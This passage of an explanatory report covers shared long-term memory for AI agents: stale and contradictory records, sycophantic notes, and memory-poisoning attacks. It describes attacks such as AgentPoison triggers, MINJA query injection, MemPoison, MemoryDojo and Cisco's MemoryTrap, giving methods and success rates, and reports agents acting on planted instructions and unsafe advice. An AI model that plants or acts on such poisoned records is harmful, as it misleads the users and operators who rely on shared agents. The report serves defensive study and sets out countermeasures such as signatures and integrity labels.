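Cleaning worked well on Slack because the shared state there was conversation, and deleting the sentence deleted the convention. EHRAgent also stores code, and the cleaner left the code largely as it was. In one case a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the last reading with the first. The cleaner removed the user's request from the text but kept the code, so a later user who asked for the ordinary change got 26 instead of −1. (The size of the change was 1, so the code was probably wrong for the first user too.)

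A programmer could find and remove a single rounding command, but a procedural convention can shape a whole program, including the order in which it joins tables. Yang and colleagues suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code each time. This loses some of the saved work that made the record worth sharing, but it seems worthwhile for the luggage shop's query, which takes seconds to write again.

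Users' records can also get mixed when the software loses track of whose they are. Lum and Zhang found during development that one user's memory contaminated another's when several trials ran at once and the software used an agent's identifier in place of the user's. Their software now looks for the user's identifier in the request, then in the latest session and then in a registry. If all three fail, it still uses the agent's identifier, though it would be safer not to write the record.

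### Facts that go out of date

A record can also become wrong for everybody. Suppose that in June the payment company starts using R-31 to mean that the billing address doesn't match. The old record still closely matches any question about R-31, so instances keep retrieving it. But deleting it isn't always right. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes tracking how memories depend on one another, notes that a stale memory may still be valid as history. For example, an auditor who asks why an instance requested a new card in May needs to know what the code meant then.

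An agent given new information may not use it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which later evidence overturns something in an agent's memory, and tests whether models can recognise that the old belief is out of date, reject a question that presupposes it, and change their behaviour without a reminder. For R-31, a model would have to report the new meaning when asked, correct a colleague who asks which new card the customer should use, and check the address the next time a refund fails.

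Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a question, and they struggled to recognize when one change should invalidate related memories. The second weakness could cause mistakes at the support firm. The June change also undermines the summary that failed refunds usually mean expired cards, the script that asks for a new card, and the handover note at the hotel chain, but its announcement mentions none of them. The scenarios in *STALE* cover changes in a single user's circumstances. The problem is probably harder with a shared store, because the instance that learns about a change is often not the one that next needs to know about it.

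Even a quick correction takes time to reach readers. In Lum and Zhang's system, agents write and read at the same time, so one agent could search before the software had indexed another's update. The designers therefore made each search wait for earlier writes about the same user. If those writes take longer than five seconds, the search goes ahead without them, because the designers preferred a possibly incomplete answer to none.

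MemClaw, the memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested, can instead finish indexing before it confirms a write. Readers then found each of eight new facts on their first search. This makes writing slower. The median write took 1.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% took around 19 seconds or more when many agents were writing at once. Still, these delays are short compared with the months for which the old R-31 record could mislead people if no instance writes the correction.

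### Contradictions and the duplicate filter

When someone does write the correction, the store has two incompatible records about R-31. If both stay active, an instance may retrieve either one, or both with no good way to choose. When a new record gives a different value for the same property of the same thing, MemClaw marks the older record as outdated and links the new one to it. This works only if the later record is the better one, so a mistaken instance that writes last could replace a true record with a false one.

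Margalit and colleagues tested the detector with 100 invented facts, such as the region in which a billing service runs. For each fact, they submitted two conflicting values, once one after the other and once simultaneously, for a total of 200 trials. In the 90 trials where the store admitted both values, the newer record always superseded the older one, but the detector found a contradiction in only 98 of the 200 trials.

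The shortfall came from a separate filter that keeps out duplicates. It compares embeddings before the store accepts a record, whereas the contradiction detector runs afterwards. Conflicting statements often use nearly the same words. "R-31 means the card has expired" and "R-31 means the address does not match" could be similar enough for the filter to reject the correction as a copy. If so, the detector never receives the correction, even though both components work as designed.

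When the duplicate filter rejects a correction, the failure is hard to see from outside because the old record stays in the store as the only active version. Margalit and colleagues checked 200 trials for two active versions of a fact and found none, but that check would not catch a rejected correction. They propose running the contradiction check before the duplicate filter when a record has a structured subject, property and value, or making the filter less strict for such records.

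The figure of 98 out of 200 is an unreliable measure of how often corrections get lost. The filter rejected 206 writes and admitted 194. Both writes were admitted in 90 trials, which accounts for 180 of the admitted writes, so 14 trials had one write admitted and 96 had none. In those 96 trials, the filter can't have rejected the second value as a copy of the first, because the first wasn't in the store, so it must have matched text that was already there.

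Margalit and colleagues say that most rejections were exact duplicates, and that they could not separate the effect of the filter from the limited variety of their generated text. Only the 14 trials with one write admitted show the pattern expected when a filter blocks a correction. In 8 of these, the software still detected a contradiction because the other trial for the same fact had supplied a conflicting record. The test shows that supersession works when both records get in, but the order of the components gives good reason to expect that some corrections won't get in. The makers also ran the test themselves, in a single tenant, so other customers' records might produce very different rejection rates.

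An earlier version of the test exposed another gap. The detector checks only properties that the service lists as single-valued, since a customer may have two phone numbers without any contradiction. Margalit and colleagues had used a property that wasn't on this list, and the software skipped the check without a warning. An operator should test the detector with the kinds of fact its own agents write, because a lesson stored as ordinary prose may have no structured property to compare.

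### What a summary keeps

A summary can preserve the influence of harmful material after removing the words that would trigger a filter. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) call this memory laundering in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions among agents. The first agent to reply was told to be hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other, while the rest had the same neutral instructions in both. A model kept a running summary, and each later agent read the summary and the message it was answering.

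A classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for a warning. All the summaries scored below 0.5, including those of hostile discussions, which averaged 0.085. Yet the later agents' replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The 0.141 average combines many polite replies with a few very hostile ones, and the top 5% scored 0.93 or more.

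Part of the gap between the two versions came from the message each agent was answering, which might itself be hostile. When Wang and colleagues removed that message and left only the summary, the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.097, so the summaries had an effect of their own. For example, a summary that mentions a heated discussion with strong disagreement contains no insults, but it gives the next agent a reason to expect a fight.

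Cleaning the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086. Removing hostile text from the messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0004. The later cleaning changed little because it altered only text that the classifier flagged, and the summaries already scored too low to be flagged.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. These results come from GPT-4o mini, while with Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 0.015 before any cleaning. The hostile agent had also been told to be hostile, though the model that wrote the summaries had not. At the support firm, the honest equivalent might be a handover note that a hotel guest "has been confrontational and disputes every explanation". Even if the note is accurate, the next instance may treat the guest as an opponent when the guest is right about the refund.

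A summary can also mislead by what it includes. In the MemForm experiments that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent's behaviour depended on which experiences it kept and the order in which it consolidated them, even when each experience was valid. If the firm's software condenses a week with many expired cards, it may draw a different rule than it would have from the week before.

### Notes that sound surer than the user

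Notes can state a claim with more certainty than its source did. Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), using 1,600 tasks, sixteen models and two frameworks for personal agents that write their own notes. In each task, a user made a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erased the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session, where the agent had only the notes it had chosen to save.

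In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent recorded this as the user's preference. The user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client and didn't mention the method, but the agent told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a stable fact or a reusable procedure. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Some of that difference may be because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to repeat it even without the saved note.

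An experiment on one model, MiniMax-M3, gives better evidence that the notes themselves matter. Editing the stored note reduced failures on questions in the same domain from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. Correcting the agent in conversation reduced them less. The model had saved the claim in only about 23% of its runs, so most runs probably had no note to edit, which would limit the average improvement. Newer models failed less often overall. GPT-6 Sol's failure rates were 15% and 13% in the two frameworks, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. But even among the newer generations, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate.

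Mao and colleagues tested one user's agent across sessions, not a store shared between users. Sharing would probably make the problem worse, because the reader would not have heard the original "I think". *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for similar failures, argues that an agent has to decide how to use a retrieved memory, for example as evidence, as background or as outdated information to ignore. The agent can do this much better if the record preserves the user's wording. For example, "A customer thinks R-31 may mean an expired card" and "R-31 means an expired card" need different amounts of checking.

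### When agents stop being independent

A majority vote loses much of its value when the voters share a record, and a larger group has more to lose. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are:

P(3 wrong) + P(4 wrong) + P(5 wrong) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

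If five agents each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five instead copy the same record, and that record has a 10% chance of being false, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, almost twelve times as often. Each agent is as accurate as before, so testing them one by one would not reveal the change.

The table gives the cases in between, assuming that an agent that relies on the record is wrong exactly when it is false, and that each of the others is still independently wrong 10% of the time.

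| Agents that rely on the shared record | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 10% |

Once three of the five agents rely on the record, the other two can't outvote them. Adding one independent checker to a group that otherwise uses the store would therefore not change the result of a simple vote, though its disagreement could still prompt someone to investigate.

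Agreement also becomes much less informative. Five independent agents all give the right answer 59% of the time and all give the wrong one 0.001% of the time, so a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 59,000 cases. Five agents that copy one record always agree and are wrong one time in ten. An operator who skips human review whenever the agents agree would let every false record through.

The same mistake can happen inside the store. Instance 35 might use the R-31 record and then save a note repeating what the code means, and three other instances might do the same. A reader would then find five records that agree, although only instance 212 worked out the meaning itself. Repeating the definition adds no evidence, though a successful refund after a new card does add some. Before counting the five records as confirmation, the reader needs to know which writers had already seen the first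 one.

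## How attackers corrupt the store and how far one false record reaches

Honest instances can create false agreement by copying one another, and an attacker can create it deliberately. Suppose a fraudster wants the support firm's customers to enter their card details on a website he controls. If he gets a record into the shared store that gives his website as the place to enter a new card after an R-31 error, the firm's own instances will send customers there, so he won't have to deceive them one at a time.

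In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a system to store a false or harmful record so that it influences later behaviour. Unlike an instance that makes an honest mistake, the attacker can choose words that the software is likely to save, find again and treat as reliable.

### What access an attacker needs

Some early research assumed that the attacker could write to the database directly. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a harmful record with a trigger, a short piece of text. The attacker searches for a trigger that places any query containing it near the harmful record in embedding space. A driving agent that retrieves the record might then brake abruptly in ordinary traffic. Queries without the trigger rarely retrieve the record, so the agent otherwise seems normal.

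At the support firm, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen administrator key would have this access, but a customer would not. Anyone with that much access also has simpler ways to do damage. *AgentPoison* now matters mainly because it shows that an attacker can control when a record is retrieved as well as what it contains.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), by Dong, Xu and colleagues, introduced MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary user's account. The attacker asks the agent a question and adds a false explanation, such as that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent uses this explanation to answer, then saves the exchange, including its own reasoning, as an example for later. The attacker repeats the question, shortening the explanation each time. The last records saved look like ordinary solved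 questions but still substitute the second patient for the first. When a doctor asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these records and look up the wrong person.

MINJA harms other people only if they share a memory store with the attacker. Dong and colleagues argue that separating users' memories would not end the threat, because an attacker could disguise their identity.

Other attackers reach the agent indirectly, by placing false information in something it will read while working, such as an email, a web page or a supplier's manual. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants false experiences among those an agent has stored. An agent that looks for past successes to imitate may then copy a procedure the attacker invented.

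In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested this route on assistants that handle email and calendars. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The attacker needs no account with the service, only the user's email address.

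They ran 16 such scenarios against five memory designs, each with four language models. Every assistant had already built up a memory of a simulated working week. About 98% of the false messages got into memory, and on average the assistants acted on them about 60% of the time. The user's later request was always one the attacker had prepared for, so these figures do not apply to an average request.

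A standard prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an agent carry out a command immediately, failed almost every time against three of the same five designs. An agent can therefore be good at refusing strangers' commands and still save a stranger's false statement as a fact. ExpeL, which treats its memories as examples of past work rather than established facts, acted on poisoned memories least often. But it followed the standard prompt injection 92% of the time, so it was not safer overall.

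### Four steps from a false record to harm

A poisoned record has to pass through several steps before it harms anybody:

end-to-end success = P(written) × P(kept) × P(retrieved) × P(acted on)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The harmful content has to get into the store and survive merging, summarising and deletion until an instance needs it. The software then has to retrieve it for a task the attacker wants to affect, and the instance has to act on it.

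Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%

Measuring only the first step, writing the false record, would give a success rate of 90%, twenty times the chance of actual harm. The step least likely to succeed has the most room for change. Getting every record written instead of nine in ten would raise the attacker's overall chance only from 4.5% to 5%, while doubling the chance of retrieval would raise it to 9%.

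Researchers use the term "attack success rate" for different steps of an attack. It can measure how often the harmful record reached the store, how often the agent obeyed the attacker's text as soon as it read it, or how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in a later task. Two papers that both report 60% may describe very different levels of danger.

### Ways into memory and the attacks that use them

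Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** The agent reads a command to remember something and saves what the command specifies.
- **Standing policy.** The developer has told the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the agent judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the context fills up or a session ends, a model summarises the session and saves the summary.
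- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

An attacker can exploit explicit instructions because language models receive commands and ordinary information as one stream of text, and can mistake a sentence in a web page for a request from the user. In the other channels, the model decides what is worth keeping, so a false statement that looks useful can be stored even if it contains no command.

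Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell of the table gives three figures: how often the harmful content got into memory, how often it then influenced a later session, and the product of the two.

| Attack class | How it works | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
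| Explicit command | Text in a document tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Conditional command | The command takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to something | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | The claim appears so often that the summary keeps it as important | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
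| Plausible false fact | A false statement looks like something the policy says to keep | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
| False precedent | An invented past success looks like a model to follow | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Poisoned procedure | A harmful step becomes part of a saved skill | Not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, conditional commands got into memory almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the two are about equally dangerous once the later session is included. The rate of getting into memory multiplied by the rate of success in the later session, averaged over the attack classes, is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

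Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to exploit when they write and retrieve memories more aggressively. Hermes has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it compacts its memory at a low limit of 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the instructions for every new session, so a poisoned record is present whether or not the task calls for it. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search.

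The explanation makes sense, but the comparison involves only two products, which differ in many ways. Changing one setting at a time on a single agent would be a better test. MPBench also leaves out memory that several users share. For email, Slack and web browsing, it gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as external data, but a real agent might find the same text without a label.

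Saved procedures may become more dangerous over time. Hermes revises its skills after using them and treats any step that ran without an error as validated. A refund script that also sends each customer's details to an outsider would still issue the refund, so the agent would count the run as a success and might build later steps around the harmful one.

### Why MINJA does worse in a store with good records

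MINJA's reported success rate was over 95% for injections and, on most datasets, over 70% for attacks. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, questioned the test conditions. MINJA's tests largely used stores with few genuine records, but a real service has usually been collecting them for a while before anyone attacks it.

The researchers used an agent that answers questions about health records and whose memory all hospital staff share. The attack tried to make it report one patient's stay in intensive care as another's. When the store was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then put six genuine records in the store before the attack, two of them about the victim, and the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

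With GPT-4o mini, the reported injection rate also fell, from 100% to 26.67%. Sunil and colleagues say this happened because the software selected genuine records about the patient ahead of the poisoned ones, so their measure of injection seems to include retrieval. With Llama, the injection rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples and ignored the false ones. Good records seem to have helped during retrieval with GPT-4o mini and after it with Llama.

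The exact percentages should be read with some caution because they don't fit the 50 versions of the attack that the study describes. Fifty attempts can only give multiples of 2%, but 6.67% and 26.67% match 1 and 4 out of 15, and Llama's injection rate of 99.95% would require more than a thousand attempts. Even with only 15 attempts, the fall from 62% is unlikely to be due to chance, but all the attempts concerned one pair of patients and one question.

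Six records are also very few, and the two about the victim probably mattered most. A large store would give less protection if it had nothing reliable on the attacker's subject. At the support firm, a false record about R-31 would compete with hundreds of correct ones, but a false record about an error code the payment company introduced yesterday would not, so an attacker would do better to target the new code.

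Wang, Yang and colleagues (*MemPoison*, 2026) tested the older attacks and a new one of their own in larger stores. They gave personal, medical and financial agents 2,000 genuine records each, and compared a store that saves text verbatim with three systems that extract and rewrite what they save. The table gives the range of end-to-end success across the three agents.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
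|---|---|---|---|
| Saves text as it arrives | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The older attacks did badly because the software often discarded part of the attacker's text, split it into separate records, or reworded it. Some of this resistance was a side effect of keeping memory tidy. The new attack does much better because it was designed to survive this processing, so an operator can't rely on the processing to keep out an attacker who knows about it.

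Every success rate in the table comes from questions that contained the attacker's trigger. In practice, the trigger has to appear in a later task, for example when a user opens a document containing it. If only one relevant task in a hundred included the trigger, a 90% success rate would mean harm in 0.9% of relevant tasks. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt *AgentPoison* to work through conversation, so its results don't measure what it could do with the direct access it was designed for.

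The new attack also did well at the second step, staying in the store. After 40 more rounds of ordinary conversation, it still succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, whether the software merged records, updated them or forgot old ones.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on which model decided what to save. On Hermes, where the same model writes to memory and answers from it, the attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. When separate software wrote to memory and Claude only answered, the rate was 88%. Claude often declined to save the harmful advice, but it usually followed the same kind of advice once it was in memory. This is a serious weakness in a store with many writers, because an instance may retrieve harmful advice that it would have declined to save itself.

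### Results on current memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed poisoned text through five memory systems over long series of tasks. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna worked with email, travel bookings, bank payments or Slack messages. In its first session, one tool result had the attacker's text added at the end. The attacker did nothing after that, so any effect on later sessions had to come through memory.

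The team first tried plain attack texts, then had another model improve them over several rounds, using feedback from practice runs on each memory system. Finally, it tested stores that already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The first two columns of figures below are for the plain texts. The retrieval and action figures are shares of all tasks after the first session.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Acted on: plain text | Acted on: improved text | Acted on: store with history |
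|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the plain text in nearly every run, yet the agent acted on it in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. In one run with Graphiti, the database contained the attacker's text word for word, but Graphiti's search returns statements about how things are related, and these left out the harmful instruction. An operator who looked only at the store's contents would overestimate the danger of that record.

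The improved texts made attacks succeed more often in every system, though not always at the same step. With Mem0, more of the texts got into memory. With Letta, the main change came after retrieval. The agent carried out the attack in about 24% of the tasks where it retrieved the plain text, and in 64% of those where it retrieved the improved one. Results from plain attack texts are therefore poor evidence of how often an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system would succeed.

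Existing memories gave some protection, as they had in the health-record study. The runs with a history also mixed all four kinds of task, which by itself lowers the figures, but the effect was still clear when the runs without a history used the same mix. In that comparison, Letta retrieved the poison in 55.7% of later tasks without the history and 7.9% with it, and the agent never acted on it in those tasks.

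An attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still affect many runs. In Memora's runs with a history, the agent carried out the attack in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of runs included at least one such task. The agents did most of their ordinary work correctly, so a check on overall performance could easily miss the problem.

Monitoring only the session in which the text arrives can also miss an attack that succeeds later. With A-Mem and the improved text, the agent carried out the attack during that session in 19% of runs, but in 44% of later tasks.

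Agents that retrieved the poisoned text also sometimes repeated the attacker's instruction when they saved accounts of their work. With A-Mem and plain text, agents retrieved at least one of these later copies in about 40% of the tasks where they retrieved any poisoned text. Several copies can make an invented rule look like established practice, as with honest notes that repeat the R-31 record.

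### What sharing adds

All the *MemoryDojo* runs involved a single agent. If other agents had shared its store, they could have retrieved the same record. An attack has to get a record written and kept only once. After that, every task that any instance performs is another chance for the record to be retrieved and acted on.

Suppose a false record is already in the support firm's store. Each instance performs 20 tasks a day, the software retrieves the record in 1% of tasks, and an instance that retrieves it acts on it half the time. The expected number of affected tasks per day is:

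instances × tasks per instance × P(retrieved) × P(acted on)

For one instance with its own store, this gives 1 × 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 affected tasks per day, or one every ten days. For all 500 instances, it gives 500 × 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 50 per day, or about one every 29 minutes.

The attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 90% chance of writing a record, and that record has a 50% chance of being kept, as in the earlier calculation, then one attempt leaves a lasting record 45% of the time. Three independent attempts would leave at least one 83% of the time.

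The factor of 500 assumes that pooling doesn't change the chance of retrieval. In a shared store, the false record competes with good records from every instance. If that reduced retrieval from 1% of tasks to 0.1%, the record would affect 5 tasks a day instead of 50. That is still 50 times as many as it would affect in a single instance's store. Pooling would have to make retrieval 500 times less likely to cancel the extra reach.

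Sharing may also help the operator find the record sooner. If 2% of affected tasks lead somebody to report the problem, the first report comes after an average of 50 affected tasks, however many instances use the store. The shared store would reach that number in a day. A single instance would take 500 days, and by then the record might be obsolete. But once the report arrives, each day the operator delays affects 50 more tasks in the shared store.

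A shared store also lets the attacker start with whichever tenant is easiest to deceive. With 40 separate stores, a customer of the luggage shop could at worst poison that shop's records. If the stores are pooled, a hotel chain that checks its own customers carefully could still receive a false record from a tenant that doesn't.

Workplace assistants already allow this kind of access between coworkers. Wang et al. give the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that gives everyone in a Slack channel one shared agent, which builds up context over time. A message from any member, or from someone who has taken over a member's account, could influence what the agent later tells the others. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the same risk in AutoGen, a framework in which several agents can read one group conversation. If an attacker corrupts an early message,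 every agent that joins later reads it.

*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks between users who share an agent. One user's messages corrupt the persistent state that the agent keeps for the whole group, and the agent then misbehaves for another user. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account because both use the same agent. An attacker can plant content that is useful only to himself, unlike the honest conventions in *No Attacker Needed*.

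Agents that share no store can also pass harmful text to one another, but the text has to survive each transfer. Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which an attack spread through random conversations among up to a million simulated agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack moved between personal assistants through the documents their users exchanged. In larger simulations, it reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight transfers. If each transfer worked 80% of the time, a given chain of eight would succeed only about 17% of the time, although a population has many possible chains. With a shared store, every instance can retrieve the original record directly.

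### MemoryTrap and the evidence outside research

Researchers at Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A Cisco author calls the finding MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for the security organisation OWASP.

The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. npm packages can run code during installation, and one of these rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. It also changed the agent's settings so that the attacker's text accompanied every request, and made memory switch back on if the user disabled it.

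Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions, so the model treated the attacker's text as authoritative. The researchers first planted an instruction to begin every reply with a harmless phrase, and the model complied each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store a secret key for an outside service. The model recommended a source file that the project would save and share, and gave no warning.

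Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, which removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the risk, because memory files no longer have the same authority over the model. Anthropic's position was that it fully trusts the user of a machine and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

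Anthropic's argument is partly convincing, since a program that can rewrite a user's files can already steal or destroy them. But poisoned memory also lets the attacker deliver bad advice through a tool the programmer trusts, and that advice continues in other projects long after the malicious package is installed. In the access it uses, MemoryTrap is closer to *AgentPoison* than to MINJA, because the package writes to memory directly.

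Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, introduces MemoryTrap as showing that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's own account demonstrates only that the attack persisted across projects, sessions and restarts on one user's machine. Cisco says insecure practices could spread to teammates, but describes no test of this.

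Dash and colleagues list incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Security researchers demonstrated the Gemini and Bedrock attacks, which shows that the products were vulnerable but not that criminals had used the flaw. The Microsoft report, from February 2026, is better evidence of real use. It describes businesses trying to plant memories that lead people's assistants to recommend them, which Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning.

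*MemoryDojo* also cites a May 2026 report by the security company Socket that attackers had spread a cryptocurrency-stealing program through 34 software packages on npm and two similar services, so real attackers already use the kind of entry point that Cisco exploited. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot into giving them access, though this doesn't appear to have involved the chatbot's memory.

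Neither Dash and colleagues nor *MemoryDojo* describes a case in which an attacker planted a record in a pooled store and harmed another customer. Such an attack could be hard to notice, because the false record would look like the others and most of the agents' work would still be correct. The support firm has good reason to think an attack on its store is feasible, but no one can yet reliably estimate how often one would happen.

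## Checking what is written and tracing where it came from

Once the fraudster's record about R-31 is in the shared store, it looks much like an honest one. The support firm has a better chance of stopping it when it is being written or when an instance is about to act on it. The table lists seven checks in the order the software applies them.

| Step | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
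| Authenticate the writer | Strangers and programs that write to the store without a key | False records from an honest instance that a customer has deceived |
| Label the source by the channel it came through | Outside text that claims to come from the operator | False statements from a source the operator trusts |
| Hold the record in quarantine | Harm before anyone has checked it | Whatever the later tests miss |
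| Test the content | Open commands, and claims that documentation contradicts | Plausible claims that nobody can look up |
| Admit it with a limited scope | Rapid spread to every tenant | Harm to the first readers, and records that wait for a trigger |
| Log it in tamper-evident form | Secret edits and deletions afterwards | Records that were false from the start |
| Check the label again before a consequential action | Unverified records that would move money or change an account | Bad advice that leads to no action the software checks |

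Lin and colleagues call the first checks write authorisation and treat them as a minimum requirement. Every record needs an authenticated source and must pass an explicit check before the software merges it into long-term memory. A writer can't meet this requirement by marking its own record as approved. They also distinguish permission to store a value from permission to act on it, so the system needs one check before storing a value and another before acting on it.

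### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given text, and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. If instance 212 signs the R-31 record and someone later changes a word, verification fails. Signatures therefore protect against an attacker who can write to the database but has no key, which is roughly the situation in *AgentPoison*.

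A signature doesn't show that a record is true. In MINJA, the deceived agent saves the false record itself, so the signature would be valid. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested this limit in a scripted simulation with no calls to a real model. They ran three kinds of attack against no defence, signatures with a log, and their full system. Signatures with a log stopped the *AgentPoison*-style attack, but not false past experiences or harmful summaries that the agent had written under its own name. The full system stopped all three.

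The log in that test protects records after they enter the store. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely when the text changes. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

If somebody secretly edits the second record, h₂ changes and so does the root. Proving that one record belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The operator has to keep copies of earlier roots somewhere the database administrator can't alter them, or the administrator could edit a record and recompute every hash above it. The log preserves false records as well as true ones, which will help whoever later has to work out when a false one arrived.

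### Labels that limit what a record can change

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Kenneth Biba proposed a rule to protect data from corruption: less trusted data must not alter more trusted data. If every source has an integrity level, anything derived from several sources gets at most the lowest of their levels:

level(output) ≤ min( level(input₁), …, level(inputₙ) )

Suppose the payment company's documentation has level 3, the support firm's own logs level 2 and customers' messages level 1. An instance that combines all three can write only level 1 records, which can't overwrite level 3 records. The fraudster could still put his website into the store, but it couldn't replace the official address.

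If the rule were applied strictly, the store would have hardly any trusted lessons, because almost every lesson at a support firm starts with a customer's message. The operator therefore needs a way to raise a label, and doing so is usually called endorsement. R-31 could go from level 1 to level 3 once someone has found the same meaning in the payment company's documentation. Attackers will target endorsement, so the firm shouldn't leave it to a model that has just read the attacker's text.

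The labels also have to come from outside the model. Bhattarai and Vu argue that an attacker can in principle fool any filter that decides from the text alone, however well its developers train it, because commands and data reach a model as one stream of text. Databases solved a similar problem by taking commands and user input separately, so that a customer's surname can't run as a command. For an agent, software would label text by the channel it came through, such as a customer's chat or the payment company's server, and a program without a language model would check the label.

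Their theorem proves only that some attacker's text has a nonzero chance of getting past a learned filter, which could mean one attempt in two or one in a billion. They accept that filters reduce attacks in practice. Their own guarantee covers only actions that the policy forbids. If the policy lets instances send customers any link, sending the fraudster's link is an authorised action.

Two designs from 2025 apply integrity rules to agents. Fides, as Ouyang and Hou describe it, enforces confidentiality and integrity labels when an agent plans its actions. CaMeL separates the data an agent handles from what controls its next action. With this separation, an instance could take a delivery address from a customer's email, but a sentence in the email couldn't add a step that changes the payment account.

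Both protect the task in progress. According to Ouyang and Hou, Fides doesn't preserve its labels when a model writes a new memory from what it has read. If an instance reads the fraudster's message on Monday and saves an unlabelled summary, Tuesday's task starts with a false record that looks like the firm's own knowledge.

### How a summary loses its source

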